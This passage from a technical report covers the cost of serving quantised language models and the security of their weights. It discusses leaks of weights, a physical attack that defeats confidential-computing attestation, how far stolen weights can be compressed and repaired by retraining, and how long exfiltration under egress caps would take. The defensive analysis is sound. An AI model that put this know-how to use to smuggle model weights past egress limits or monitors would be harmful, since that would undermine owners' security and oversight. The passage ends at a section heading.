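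In a mixture-of-experts model, fewer users share each weight read, because their tokens go to different experts. The Moonshot model sends each token to 8 of 385 experts. If each token were assigned to experts independently, the server would have to read about 74% of the experts in each layer to serve 64 users, and each expert it read would process fewer than two tokens on average. For each expert to receive 300 tokens, the server would need more than 14,000 users in the same step.

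In a mixture-of-experts model, reading weights remains the bottleneck at much higher traffic than in a dense model, so compression keeps helping there too. Operators with very heavy traffic can still make arithmetic the bottleneck by spreading the experts over dozens of chips and pooling requests from all their users.

### A trillion-parameter model in chips and dollars

Costing a deployment takes three numbers: how many chips hold the model, what they cost per hour and how many tokens each produces. SemiAnalysis combines the last two like this:

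cost per million tokens = hourly price of a chip × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip)

A B200 has 180 GB of memory. The weights could barely fit on 12 chips at 16 bits or 6 at 8 bits, but the server also needs memory for conversations, and operators usually use chips in groups of four or eight. Serving the model therefore takes 16 chips at 16 bits, 8 at 8 bits and 4 in NVFP4.

The hourly cost of a GPU depends on whether the operator rents or owns it. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* listed the rental price of a B200 at $6.94 per hour in November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning one at $1.73 per hour for a very large cloud company.

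SemiAnalysis measured 3,879 tokens per second per chip on the Moonshot model in NVFP4, with each user receiving 32 tokens per second. The 8-bit and 16-bit figures below are estimates that assume output per chip halves each time the number of bits doubles.

| | 16 bits | 8 bits | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.56 TB |
| B200 chips | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Rent per hour | $111 | $56 | $28 |
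| Tokens per second per chip | 970 | 1,940 | 3,879 |
| Cost per million tokens, rented | $1.99 | $0.99 | $0.50 |
| Cost per million tokens, owned | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.12 |

All three deployments produce about 15,500 tokens per second, or 41 billion a month. Going from 16 bits to NVFP4 cuts the monthly rent for that output from about $81,000 to $20,000.

These costs assume full load. If users keep the chips only 40% busy, the NVFP4 cost rises from $0.50 to $1.24 per million tokens. Both figures count prompt tokens as well as output tokens, and the test had about eight prompt tokens for every output token. Charging the whole cost to output tokens would raise the full-load figure to $4.47 per million, which is fairer to compare with a price for output.

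Serving each user faster also costs more. When SemiAnalysis gave each user 111 tokens per second instead of 32, output per chip fell to 947 tokens per second, which comes to $2.03 per million tokens at the November rent. A customer who can wait until the next day for results should cost far less to serve than a programmer who needs them immediately.

An operator should measure the output per chip, because the formulas give only a ceiling. According to *Inference Arithmetic*, real systems running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reach 20–50% of the theoretical peak. But measurements go out of date quickly. In May, SemiAnalysis put the cost of the NVFP4 model on owned B200s at $0.23 per million tokens, with each user receiving 67 tokens per second. A later test at 64 tokens per second per user gave $0.13, and a cheaper chip explains only about a quarter of the drop. On GB200 chips, which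 NVIDIA links together in racks of 72, the same service cost $0.06.

### Vendors' claims and independent tests

NVIDIA's claims for 4-bit formats are mostly peak figures. Huang and colleagues report up to 4× the matrix arithmetic of 16-bit formats and about 3× the peak output of 8-bit formats on the same hardware.

Independent results vary much more. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a dense model gained little from 4-bit precision (*Llama 3.3 70B · B200 · Precision Comparison*). Among mixture-of-experts models, Qwen 3.5 gained more (*Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B200 · Precision comparison*), and GLM 5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, gained more still (*GLM 5/5.1 · B200 · Precision comparison*). DeepSeek-R1 gained the most (*DeepSeek R1 · B200 · Precision Comparison* and *DeepSeek R1 · GB300 NVL72 · Precision Comparison*).

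| Model | Chip | Output per chip, 4 bits ÷ 8 bits | Example cost per million tokens, 8 bits → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (dense) | B200 | 1.13–1.35× | $0.12 → $0.09 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | B200 | 1.6–1.7× | $0.07 → $0.04 |
| GLM 5 | B200 | 2.5× | $0.84 → $0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | B200 | 2.2–3.8× | $0.20 → $0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | 3.4–8.2× | $0.18 → $0.05 |

The costs are for different speeds and prompt lengths, so only the two prices within each row are comparable.

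Halving the bits per weight can at most halve the weight data that must be read and roughly double the arithmetic speed. The gain is smaller in practice because some layers stay at higher precision. Red Hat found that NVFP4 files were only 1.5 to 1.8 times smaller than FP8 ones. Smaller weights also leave memory for more simultaneous conversations, which can raise the gain above 2× but is unlikely to raise it to 8×. SemiAnalysis uses the best available setup for each format, which may include speculative decoding, where a faster method drafts several tokens and the model checks them together. The highest ratios for DeepSeek-R1 therefore probably reflect better-tuned 4-bit software as well as the smaller format.

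For planning a move from 8 bits to 4, a gain of 1.1–1.4× seems reasonable for a dense model and 1.6–2.5× for a mixture-of-experts model. The estimate of 2× in the trillion-parameter example falls within that second range. (Some of SemiAnalysis' pages describe such savings as "267% cheaper". In that case the cost fell from $0.202 to $0.055, a drop of 73%.)

Claims about new hardware need even more care. Bacudo (2026), *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, reported that NVIDIA has advertised up to 35 times lower cost per token than its older Hopper chips. That figure also comes from SemiAnalysis data, but it applies to fast responses from a system of 72 linked chips and includes every improvement between the two generations, not only compression. When SemiAnalysis compared single servers, it found that B200s running NVFP4 were up to 2.95 times cheaper per token than Hopper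 H200s running INT4.

Compressing a model can make it cost more to run. Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare developed a lossless format that makes a model 15–22% smaller, but unpacking the weights during use lowered output by 30–40%, according to *Unweight*, by Galicer, Nikulin and Branch.

### Scarce memory and scarce chips

Memory prices have made compression more valuable in 2026. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the world's memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

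In a data centre, moving a trillion-parameter model from 16 bits to NVFP4 frees more than 1.4 TB of the most expensive kind of memory. The memory shortage also gives phone makers a strong reason to shrink the models they put on phones, but it limits how many people can run one. IDC expects only 180 million phones priced under $200 to ship in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

Chinese companies have a further reason to compress, because they cannot buy all the chips they want. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. A company short of chips can serve more customers only by getting more tokens from each one. The shortage probably helps explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek train their models for 4-bit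 weights instead of leaving the conversion to users. On a Chinese accelerator without 4-bit arithmetic, though, these weights would save memory and reading time but little else.

By autumn 2026, 4-bit formats had become the normal choice for serving large open models. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists the best current setup for each combination of model and chip, and all but one use a 4-bit format. A company that serves the same model in 8 bits has to charge more than its competitors or accept a lower margin.

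### Who keeps the saving

Customers seem to be keeping most of the savings at the moment. Silicon Data's index of what the market pays for tokens fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million in the week to 21 November 2026. Serving the example's trillion-parameter model on rented chips costs $0.50 per million tokens in NVFP4 and $0.99 in 8 bits. At the market's average price, an operator would make a small profit at 4 bits and a loss at 8. The index covers hundreds of models, so the right price for this one could be quite different, but the example shows that some operators have little choice but to compress.

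Part of the drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models, since the index weights prices by use. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the year's fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that a fairly cheap model now does a lot of the work, and that the heaviest business users are slowing their spending the most. Small models therefore push down the price of large ones, and companies with large models have to cut costs to compete.

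Chip owners have also taken a share of the saving, because GPU rents rose over the year while token prices fell. A B200 now rents for four times what it costs a large cloud company to own, so cloud companies that own their chips can keep much more of the saving than start-ups that rent them. Rents may since have started to fall, because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in recent weeks.

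Competition limited the middlemen's share even before the price war. Erdil found that 2024 prices for two Llama 3 models were less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

Cheaper tokens appear to raise total use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox, but total spending can still fall. If the price halves, spending rises only if customers use more than twice as many tokens. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* estimated that revenue from running models was growing 3× a year or more at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even as the models became smaller and cheaper. Phillips reports that in 2026 use surged again but spending slowed sharply.

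Better models also increase use, so lower prices do not explain all the growth. Still, an operator should not expect compression to shrink its chip fleet by the full compression ratio, because some of the freed capacity will go to new demand. Serving that demand also sends more text out of the servers, which makes it harder to keep egress limits low.

### More copies in more hands

Compression changes who can hold a model as well as what it costs. The table gives the minimum hardware for three sizes of model.

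| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights in a 4-bit format | Where the smaller version runs | Who has physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.7 GB | A good phone | Every user |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 64 GB | One 80 GB chip | Staff of a small company |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 0.56 TB | Half of an eight-chip server | Staff of a customer or cloud site |

The formula for a single user also applies to phones. A phone that reads about 70 GB per second from memory could produce at most 12 tokens per second from the 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and 41 in the 4-bit format. Twelve tokens per second is barely fast enough for comfortable reading, and the 16-bit weights would take up 6 GB, leaving little memory for other apps. Compression makes such a model practical on a phone, but everyone who buys the phone then has a copy of the weights.

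Companies such as banks and hospitals often want a model in their own data centre because they can't send their records elsewhere. At 16 bits, a trillion-parameter model needs two eight-chip servers with a fast link between them. In NVFP4 it needs half a server, so many more customers can host it. Google announced in 2025 that customers could run its closed Gemini models on their own premises.

Compression also lets cloud companies put models at more sites. Cloudflare wants to run models within 50 milliseconds of 95% of the world's internet users, and Galicer and colleagues list faster distribution to sites worldwide as a benefit of their compression method. Each new site that holds a closed model is another place it could be stolen from. That risk doesn't apply to Llama-3.1-8B, the model Cloudflare used to test the method, because anyone can download it.

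Suppose each site has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking its copy of the weights. The chance that at least one copy leaks in a year is 3% with three sites and 95% with 300. Real sites share software and staff, so their risks are not independent, and a shared weakness can expose many sites at once.

One of the leaks that RAND cites involved an older Mistral model. In early 2024 the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised version of it, so the leak did not require breaking into Mistral's own servers.

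The same hardware figures apply to anyone with a leaked copy. On rented B200s, a 4-bit trillion-parameter model costs about $28 an hour to run, compared with $111 at 16 bits. Small criminal groups that would struggle to serve the largest models at scale could afford $28 an hour, though they would still need to make the software work.

### What encryption can protect

Encrypting the weights on disk adds little overhead and protects them if somebody steals a drive or intercepts a delivery. It protects them much less while the model is running, because the chip has to work on the unencrypted numbers. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but they are still far too slow for large language models.

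On a phone, the key and the weights are both on a device that the user controls. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined popular Android apps that contained machine-learning models and found that 41% did not protect the models at all. They could still extract models from 66% of the protected apps with fairly simple techniques. Phones have improved since then, and a secure chip can make extraction harder, but an owner should assume that someone will eventually extract any model installed on millions of phones.

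### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to protect the weights while a model runs on someone else's machine. The processor sets aside an isolated area of memory that the machine's own administrators and operating system cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the owner keeps the key until the machine passes a check called attestation:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the isolated area and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware.
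2. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
3. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key to the isolated area, where the software decrypts the weights and loads them onto the AI chip.

RAND recommended the technique in 2024, and Google's arrangement for running Gemini on customers' premises uses it.

Confidential computing slows models only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the AI chip. A 7% slowdown would add about $0.04 to the $0.50 that a million tokens cost in the rented NVFP4 example. Zhu and colleagues tested only single chips, so an operator who spreads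 a model over several should measure the slowdown again. Setting up the key server, approving each software update and diagnosing faults in memory that engineers can't inspect will probably cost more than the lost speed.

The protection is weakest against people who can open the machine. In 2025 academic researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including some of the keys used for attestation. With these keys, a machine can pass attestation without providing the protection. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise, so a routine software update will not solve the problem.

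Confidential computing's main weakness is physical attack. This matters most on customers' premises, where the people the owner wants to keep out may have the server to themselves. With confidential computing, stealing the weights there takes specialised skills and time alone with the hardware, rather than just copying a file. That will stop most curious employees, but an owner shouldn't rely on it against a customer backed by a state. The technology is more useful at a cloud site with guards and cameras, which help prevent physical attacks while it protects the weights from remote administrators.

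This protection also depends on the approved software being secure. A flaw in the inference server can expose the weights from inside the protected area, and attestation confirms only that the flawed program is the one the owner approved. The protected area still has to send out answers, so the owner needs separate controls on what leaves it.

An owner can limit the damage from theft by choosing where to deploy each model. A small distilled model on a phone exposes skills that competitors could partly copy through an API anyway, whereas a 4-bit copy of the company's best model exposes nearly all the capabilities it paid to develop. The best model should therefore stay at a few guarded sites, even if customers elsewhere wait a few more milliseconds for each answer. If a contract requires running that model on a customer's premises, the owner should use confidential computing, restrict and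 record physical access, and set a price that accounts for the risk of a leak.

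## How small weights can get when speed does not matter

A company that serves a model rarely compresses it below about 4 bits per weight, because its chips have to read the weights at full speed. A thief can compress it further and then retrain it to recover some of the lost quality. A defender therefore needs to know how small the weights can get before the model is no longer worth stealing.

### What lossless compression saves

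Most 16-bit models use BF16, a format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent records which power-of-two range a number falls in, such as 0.25 to 0.5 or 0.5 to 1. Eight bits allow 256 ranges, but most trained weights fall into a few of them. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 40 exponents appear in the models it examined. In the three models that *ZipServ* (2026) covers, the three most common exponents account for more than 67% of the weights.

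Lossless methods give common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes. Entropy is the smallest average code length that still allows exact recovery when each value is coded separately:

entropy in bits = sum over all values of p × log₂(1 ÷ p)

In this formula, p is the share of weights with a given exponent. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 30% of them are between 0.5 and 1 in size, 27% between 1 and 2, 19% between 0.25 and 0.5, and 10% between 0.125 and 0.25. The remaining 14% have rarer exponents. The sum over all exponents is 2.545 bits, which matches the figure in *LCT* (2026) for a bell curve in BF16. Real models come close to this, and the three in *ZipServ* have 2.57–2.74 bits.

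The sign and fraction look random, so a lossless method has to store all eight of their bits. Adding 2.6 bits for the exponent gives 10.6 bits per weight, so the best possible ratio is 16 ÷ 10.6, or about 1.5×. DFloat11, the format that Zhang and colleagues designed, nearly reaches this ratio. It shrinks Llama-3.1-405B by 32%, from 812 GB to 551 GB.

Cloudflare's Unweight shrinks the tables it compresses by about 30%, but Llama-3.1-8B as a whole by only about 22%, because it does not compress the attention tables and some others. In the version meant for running the model, Galicer and colleagues also skip a third of the compressible tables, which lowers the saving to 13%. They skip all these tables for the sake of speed, so a thief who did not need speed would not have to skip them.

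8-bit weights compress less, since the FP8 exponent has only four bits. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of 9.8–14.8% on FP8 language models and a reduction in DeepSeek-R1 from 623 GB to 530 GB. The paper also derives a "compression limit near FP4.67", but that figure counts only one fraction bit, along with a sign bit and 2.67 bits for the exponent. FP8 weights have three fraction bits, and keeping them all takes 6.67 bits per weight. That saves 17%, not much more than the paper measured.

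Published figures for 4-bit weights conflict. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that lossless methods could shrink some models by up to 10× and finds the largest gaps in plain INT4 and FP4. But *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports that FP4 values look almost random and that only their scales compress.

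The difference probably comes from the scales. If a 4-bit code carries only 0.4 bits of information, at least 92% of the weights must share a single value. That can happen when one scale covers a whole table and a few outliers stretch it so far that nearly all the other weights round to zero, but the model would then hardly work. With a scale for every 16 weights, as in NVFP4, weights that follow a bell curve spread over the whole grid, and each code carries roughly 3.9 bits. Tan and colleagues themselves found that formats with grouped scales could be shrunk by only 1.1–1.3×. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) cites tests in which already quantised files shrank to 85–91% of their size, or not at all.

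Lossless compression therefore shrinks a trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to about 1.3 TB if the model starts in BF16. If it starts in NVFP4, it shrinks only from 0.56 TB to perhaps 0.48 TB, so lossless compression adds little to the risk of theft for an owner who already serves a 4-bit model.

### The limit on lossy compression

To go further, a thief has to accept changes to the weights. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest error that any method can achieve with a given number of bits. For independent weights that follow a bell curve, the limit is:

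smallest average squared error = variance × 2^(−2 × bits)

The variance measures how widely the weights spread around their average. It is also the error from storing nothing and replacing every weight with the average. Each added bit cuts the smallest possible error to a quarter, so 1 bit leaves 25% of the variance and 2 bits leave 6.25%.

Rounding each weight separately falls well short of this limit. *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression* (van der Ouderaa, van Baalen and colleagues, 2026) reports that evenly spaced rounding at 2 bits per weight leaves an error of 15%, while rounding 24 weights together reduces it to 7.8%. The 24 weights share 48 bits, enough to pick one of about 281 trillion points in a 24-dimensional space. The points are arranged in the Leech lattice, a known mathematical pattern that packs them as densely as possible. *NestQuant* (2025) explains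 that quantisers can get ever closer to the limit by rounding more weights at once.

A perfect method for rounding bell-curve weights would reach the same 7.8% error with 1.84 bits per weight instead of 2, which would make the file only 8% smaller. A defender can therefore rule out a much smaller file from better rounding alone. Any large reduction would have to come from choosing which errors to allow, using patterns among the weights, or retraining.

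Errors in weights with large inputs change the output more, so it helps to confine the errors to weights with small inputs. AWQ and Wanda both use this principle. Suppose half the weights receive inputs with a variance of 16 and the other half receive inputs with a variance of 1. Giving every weight 1 bit leaves an error equal to 25% of the output's variance. Giving 2 bits to each weight in the first half and none to the second takes the same storage and reduces the error to 12%.

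Information theorists call this waterfilling. In *WaterSIC*, Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) built a quantiser on this principle. They proved that, when weights follow a bell curve and errors are small, it needs at most 0.255 bits per weight more than the theoretical minimum. GPTQ, the older method that makes rounding errors cancel out, can exceed that minimum by any amount. The table shows the paper's results for a small Llama model after its scales were also tuned.

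| Bits per weight | Smallest possible weight error, share of variance | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Almost none | 9.76 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 9.91 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 10.45 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 13.59 |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 18.50 |
| 1 | 25% | 30.47 |

The model loses little quality down to 3 bits, then deteriorates quickly. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model deteriorated less, with perplexity rising only from 9.73 to 10.18 at 2.125 bits. These files use codes of varying length, and Lifar and colleagues did not measure how fast a chip could unpack them, which would matter much more to an operator than to a thief.

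### Compressing first and retraining afterwards

The theoretical limit concerns how closely anyone can restore the original weights. But a thief only needs weights that work about as well, and retraining can find some. This is the central idea of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026). They compressed two of Alibaba's Qwen2 models much further than operators do, restored them to full size and retrained them on ordinary text. The perplexities below are converted from the losses they report on C4, a collection of web pages.

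| Model | Retraining | Bits per weight | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 16 | 56.5 | 27 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5 | 28 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 54.9 | 40 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4 | 72 |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 16 | 70.5 | 13 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5 | 17 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 61.2 | 24 |
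| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 48.5 | 25 |

On the smaller model at 1.15 bits, AQLM, a method for weights that have to run fast, scored 23.5, which is no better than guessing. Random weights that went through the same retraining scored 25.6, so retraining did not just teach the model the answers, and the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

MMLU probably makes the recovery look better than it was. The score fell by only 1.6 points, but perplexity rose by half, so the restored model was clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU can miss such damage, as Wen and colleagues found with pruned models. Brown and colleagues report no results for long reasoning, code or work with software tools, which are the abilities a thief would most want from a leading model.

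The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, almost half its margin over guessing. But it had about 93 times less retraining text per parameter, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the larger model scored about the same as AQLM, which suggests that brief retraining adds little until compression is severe.

Retraining takes little compute compared with the original training. A billion tokens is about 0.01% of the 7 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen2. Memory is a bigger obstacle for a large model. The usual way of updating every weight takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need 16 TB, or about 89 B200 chips, compared with four to run it in NVFP4. A state or a rival AI company could easily get that many chips, while a small criminal group might have to tune only the scales.

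### Does 16× to 100× hold up?

Brown and colleagues claim that attackers could compress weights by 16× to 100× "with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure is slightly too high, since going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is a ratio of 13.9×, and 16× would mean exactly 1 bit. At the next size down, 0.58 bits, the ratio is about 28×, but the small model had lost 8 points on MMLU and its perplexity had nearly tripled. When they model how long a theft would take, they assume 32×, which is more compression than in any result for which they give a task score.

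The evidence for ratios near 100× is much weaker. It rests largely on a claim that Llama-3-70B might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, or by 160×. The compressed model was not run on any tasks, for lack of computing power. The claim relies instead on the average squared error between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low. That would be impossible if the weights followed a bell curve. At 0.1 bits per weight, the smallest possible error would be 2^(−0.2), or 87%, of the variance, barely better than the 100% that results from setting every weight to zero.

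Brown and colleagues report, to their surprise, that larger models are easier to compress. A likely explanation is that they did not divide the error by the variance of the weights. They define the error as the plain squared difference, which depends on how large the weights are. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, deleting all of them gives an error of only 0.0001, which looks like excellent compression on a chart. Larger models tend to have smaller weights, because developers start training with smaller values when the tables are wider, so they would seem easier to compress even if they were not. Dividing each error by the variance of the model's weights would show whether they are.

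The other possible explanation is structure in the weights. The formula assumes that weights are independent and follow a bell curve, which is the hardest distribution to compress for a given variance, so real weights can only do as well or better. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) describes real weights as roughly bell-shaped with more extreme values. Those extreme values reduce the size only slightly, since even the Laplace distribution, which has much heavier tails, needs only about 0.1 bits per weight less than a bell curve when the error is small.

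Reducing the error to 5% of the variance takes 2.16 bits per weight if the weights follow a bell curve and have no patterns linking them. Reaching 0.1 bits would therefore require patterns that save about 2 bits per weight. Lifar and colleagues found no sign of savings that large. When they ran ordinary compression programs on their quantised weights, the files came out at the size expected from how often each value occurs. Those programs look mainly for repeated sequences and could miss subtler patterns, but they seem unlikely to miss a saving of 2 bits per weight.

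Tests on small models make it doubtful that a 0.1-bit file would be a useful starting point for retraining, though in principle it could be, because the thief doesn't need the original weights back. For a 70-million-parameter model, performance starts to fall sharply at about 0.1 bits according to the paper's text, but at 0.5–0.6 according to the chart's caption.

The ratios are also less alarming when the starting format is smaller. Going from a 4-bit serving format to 1.15 bits per weight makes the file only 3.5× smaller. Brown and colleagues started from 16 bits, so a defender who applied their 16× ratio to a 4-bit file would be assuming 0.25 bits per weight, well below anything they tested on tasks.

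### Other work at 2 bits and below

Results at 2 bits are now fairly good even with little retraining. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues tuned only the scales, on about 52 million tokens. MMLU scores fell from 74.9 to 69.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 65.5 to 55.7 for Llama-3-8B. Both models could still do useful work, though few companies would sell the compressed Llama as equivalent to the original.

Methods that do no retraining soon fail below 2 bits. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model's average score over eight tasks was 67.9 at 2.1 bits, 60.2 at 1.7 and 37.0 at 1.3. Its perplexity on web text rose from 6.5 to 8.4 and then to 690 over the same steps. This model, which is about the size of the one behind the 160× figure, was therefore already producing nonsense at 1.3 bits. The method uses no sample text, so a thief could do better with a method that does.

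Many formats that researchers call "1-bit" use much more than one bit per weight. Besides a plus or minus sign for each weight, they store scales and keep the most important weights at higher precision. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted all of this storage in *All for 1-Bit* and found that four such methods use between 2.5 and 3.5 bits per weight. On Llama-3-70B, whose average score is 79.1 at 16 bits, the best of the four scored 60.8 at 2.51 bits. Plain rounding to a true 1.0 bit scored 24.9. Zhao and colleagues report that their method beats the earlier ones while using 1.0 bit per weight for the tables it compresses. Embeddings and other uncompressed parts would add to the file size.

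Going below 1 bit requires a different way of storing the weights, because even a bare sign takes a whole bit. One approach replaces a table with the product of two thinner tables that contain only +1 and −1, plus some scales. Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ShamAN-Q*, give the storage cost as:

bits per weight = (r + 16) × (m + n) ÷ (m × n)

The original table has m rows and n columns, r is the width of the thin tables, and the 16 accounts for the scales. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a width of 2,032 takes exactly 1 bit per weight. At 0.1 bits the width would be only 189, so the product could express very few of the patterns the original table might contain.

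With this approach, Mei and colleagues reached a perplexity of 13.80 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at about 1 bit per weight, and 22.96 on a 0.6-billion-parameter one. At 0.8 bits, the smaller model matched the previous version's 1-bit perplexity of 27.56. The method is improving quickly, but from a poor starting point. *BTC-LLM* (2025) compressed a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose weights were already single signs. The model's average score was 43.0 at 1 bit, 43.5 at 0.8 bits and 39.6 at 0.5 bits. This small loss is less impressive because the 1-bit model was already weak.

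### How much knowledge a parameter holds

A model's minimum size can also be estimated from how much it has memorised. Lifar and colleagues cite two estimates, 2.2 and 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter, and call the research inconclusive. A trillion parameters would hold 0.28 TB of knowledge at the lower figure and 0.45 TB at the higher one. If a model were full at 2.2 bits per parameter, any method that compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter would destroy nearly half of its stored knowledge.

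These estimates are consistent with the good MMLU score at 1.15 bits, because a model may store less than it has room for, and MMLU tests a tiny part of what a model has read. The losses could fall mainly on rare facts, as they tend to with pruning, and a thief can find most facts with a search engine. The estimates therefore put a limit on how much of the whole model a thief could take, but they are of little use for predicting how small a copy can be and still write software.

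Studies also disagree about how best to use a fixed amount of storage. Lifar and colleagues cite one that favours more parameters at less than 2 bits each and another that favours fewer parameters at slightly more than 3. Both figures are below the 4 bits that operators now use, so today's serving formats could probably be compressed somewhat further.

### Training weights to resist compression

An owner could try to make a model's weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on another 100 million tokens, with a penalty whenever rows of a weight table resembled one another. Rows with less in common look more random, so they should compress less. The number of bits needed for a given error rose by 3–10%. The results were noisy, and the increase was most consistent at low bit rates.

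At best, a 0.14 TB file grows to 0.154 TB. An owner could slow a thief just as much by lowering the cap on outgoing data by 9%, without changing the model. The test also measured only error in the weights, so it does not show whether a thief who repaired the model by retraining it would need any more data.

This defence may have little room to improve. The distribution of trained weights is close to a bell curve, which is already the hardest shape to compress, so an owner can make the weights harder to compress only by removing patterns that link them. The small effect of the penalty is modest evidence that such patterns are weak, which is also a reason to doubt the 160× figure. Brown and colleagues themselves prefer a hidden watermark that helps to trace stolen weights.

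### A size to plan on

A reasonable planning range is 1 to 2 bits per parameter. At that range, a trillion-parameter model takes up 0.125–0.25 TB, which is 8–16× smaller than the 16-bit weights and 2.3–4.5× smaller than the NVFP4 file. The table also gives sizes for a model as large as Kimi K3.

| Bits per parameter | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters | What the thief would probably have |
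|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8–4.5 | 0.48–0.56 TB | 1.3–1.6 TB | An exact copy of the NVFP4 model |
| 2 | 0.25 TB | 0.70 TB | Most of the model's abilities after light retraining |
| 1 | 0.125 TB | 0.35 TB | A weaker model that needs heavy retraining |
| 0.5 | 0.06 TB | 0.18 TB | A badly damaged model |

Security teams should assume 1 bit per weight when they set limits, because overestimating the file's size would do much more harm than underestimating it. Two bits is a better guess at what a thief would choose today, since someone who goes to the trouble of breaking in will usually want a model that works well.

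Half a bit per parameter is worth including as a stress test, because methods are improving every few months and a thief who wanted only one skill could leave out part of the model. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from two large models with little harm to their coding ability. Storing the remaining experts at 1 bit per parameter would take about 0.5 bits per original parameter. The damage from removing experts and the damage from 1-bit storage might compound, so this is a possibility to guard against more than a forecast. Nothing published so far justifies planning around 0.1 bits.

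The range is uncertain in both directions because most of the experiments used dense models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A large mixture-of-experts model might compress further, while a model trained for 4-bit weights might not compress as far, since it has already learned to work with fewer bits. Owners can test how far their own model compresses by reducing it to 2, 1 and 0.5 bits per weight, retraining it and measuring the abilities they most want to protect. They have the training data and chips to do this better than most thieves could, so their result would be a sound basis for the limit.

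## Estimating how long a theft over the network would take

The security team has until the transfer finishes to notice and stop a theft over the network. Published estimates of the transfer time for a leading model range from seven minutes to more than sixteen years. Differences in the compression ratio account for only a small part of that range.

### Transfer time and the chance of detection

The minimum transfer time, T, is:

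T in days = size of the compressed weights ÷ (data leaving the servers each day × share an intruder could divert)

Suppose a thief compresses a trillion-parameter model to 1 bit per weight, or 0.125 TB. If the servers send out 1 TB a day and the thief can divert 1% of it, the transfer takes 0.125 TB ÷ 0.01 TB per day = 12.5 days. The NVFP4 file, at 0.56 TB, would take 56 days.

If the security team has the same chance, p, of detecting the theft each day, then:

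chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)^T

If the thief has a 5% chance of being detected each day, they have a 53% chance of getting the 1-bit file out undetected and a 6% chance of doing so with the NVFP4 file.

Both formulas come from Brown and colleagues. They assume that the intruder already controls the servers and can read the weights, but has no physical access. They also assume that the operator sends out only as much data as customers need and checks that all of it has the expected format. The intruder therefore has to hide the weights in ordinary answers to accounts the intruder controls.

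A security team should base its figure for daily outgoing data on the enforced cap, if there is one, rather than on average traffic. The cap has to be higher than average traffic to allow for busy hours, and an intruder may be able to use the difference.

### From 6,000 days to seven minutes

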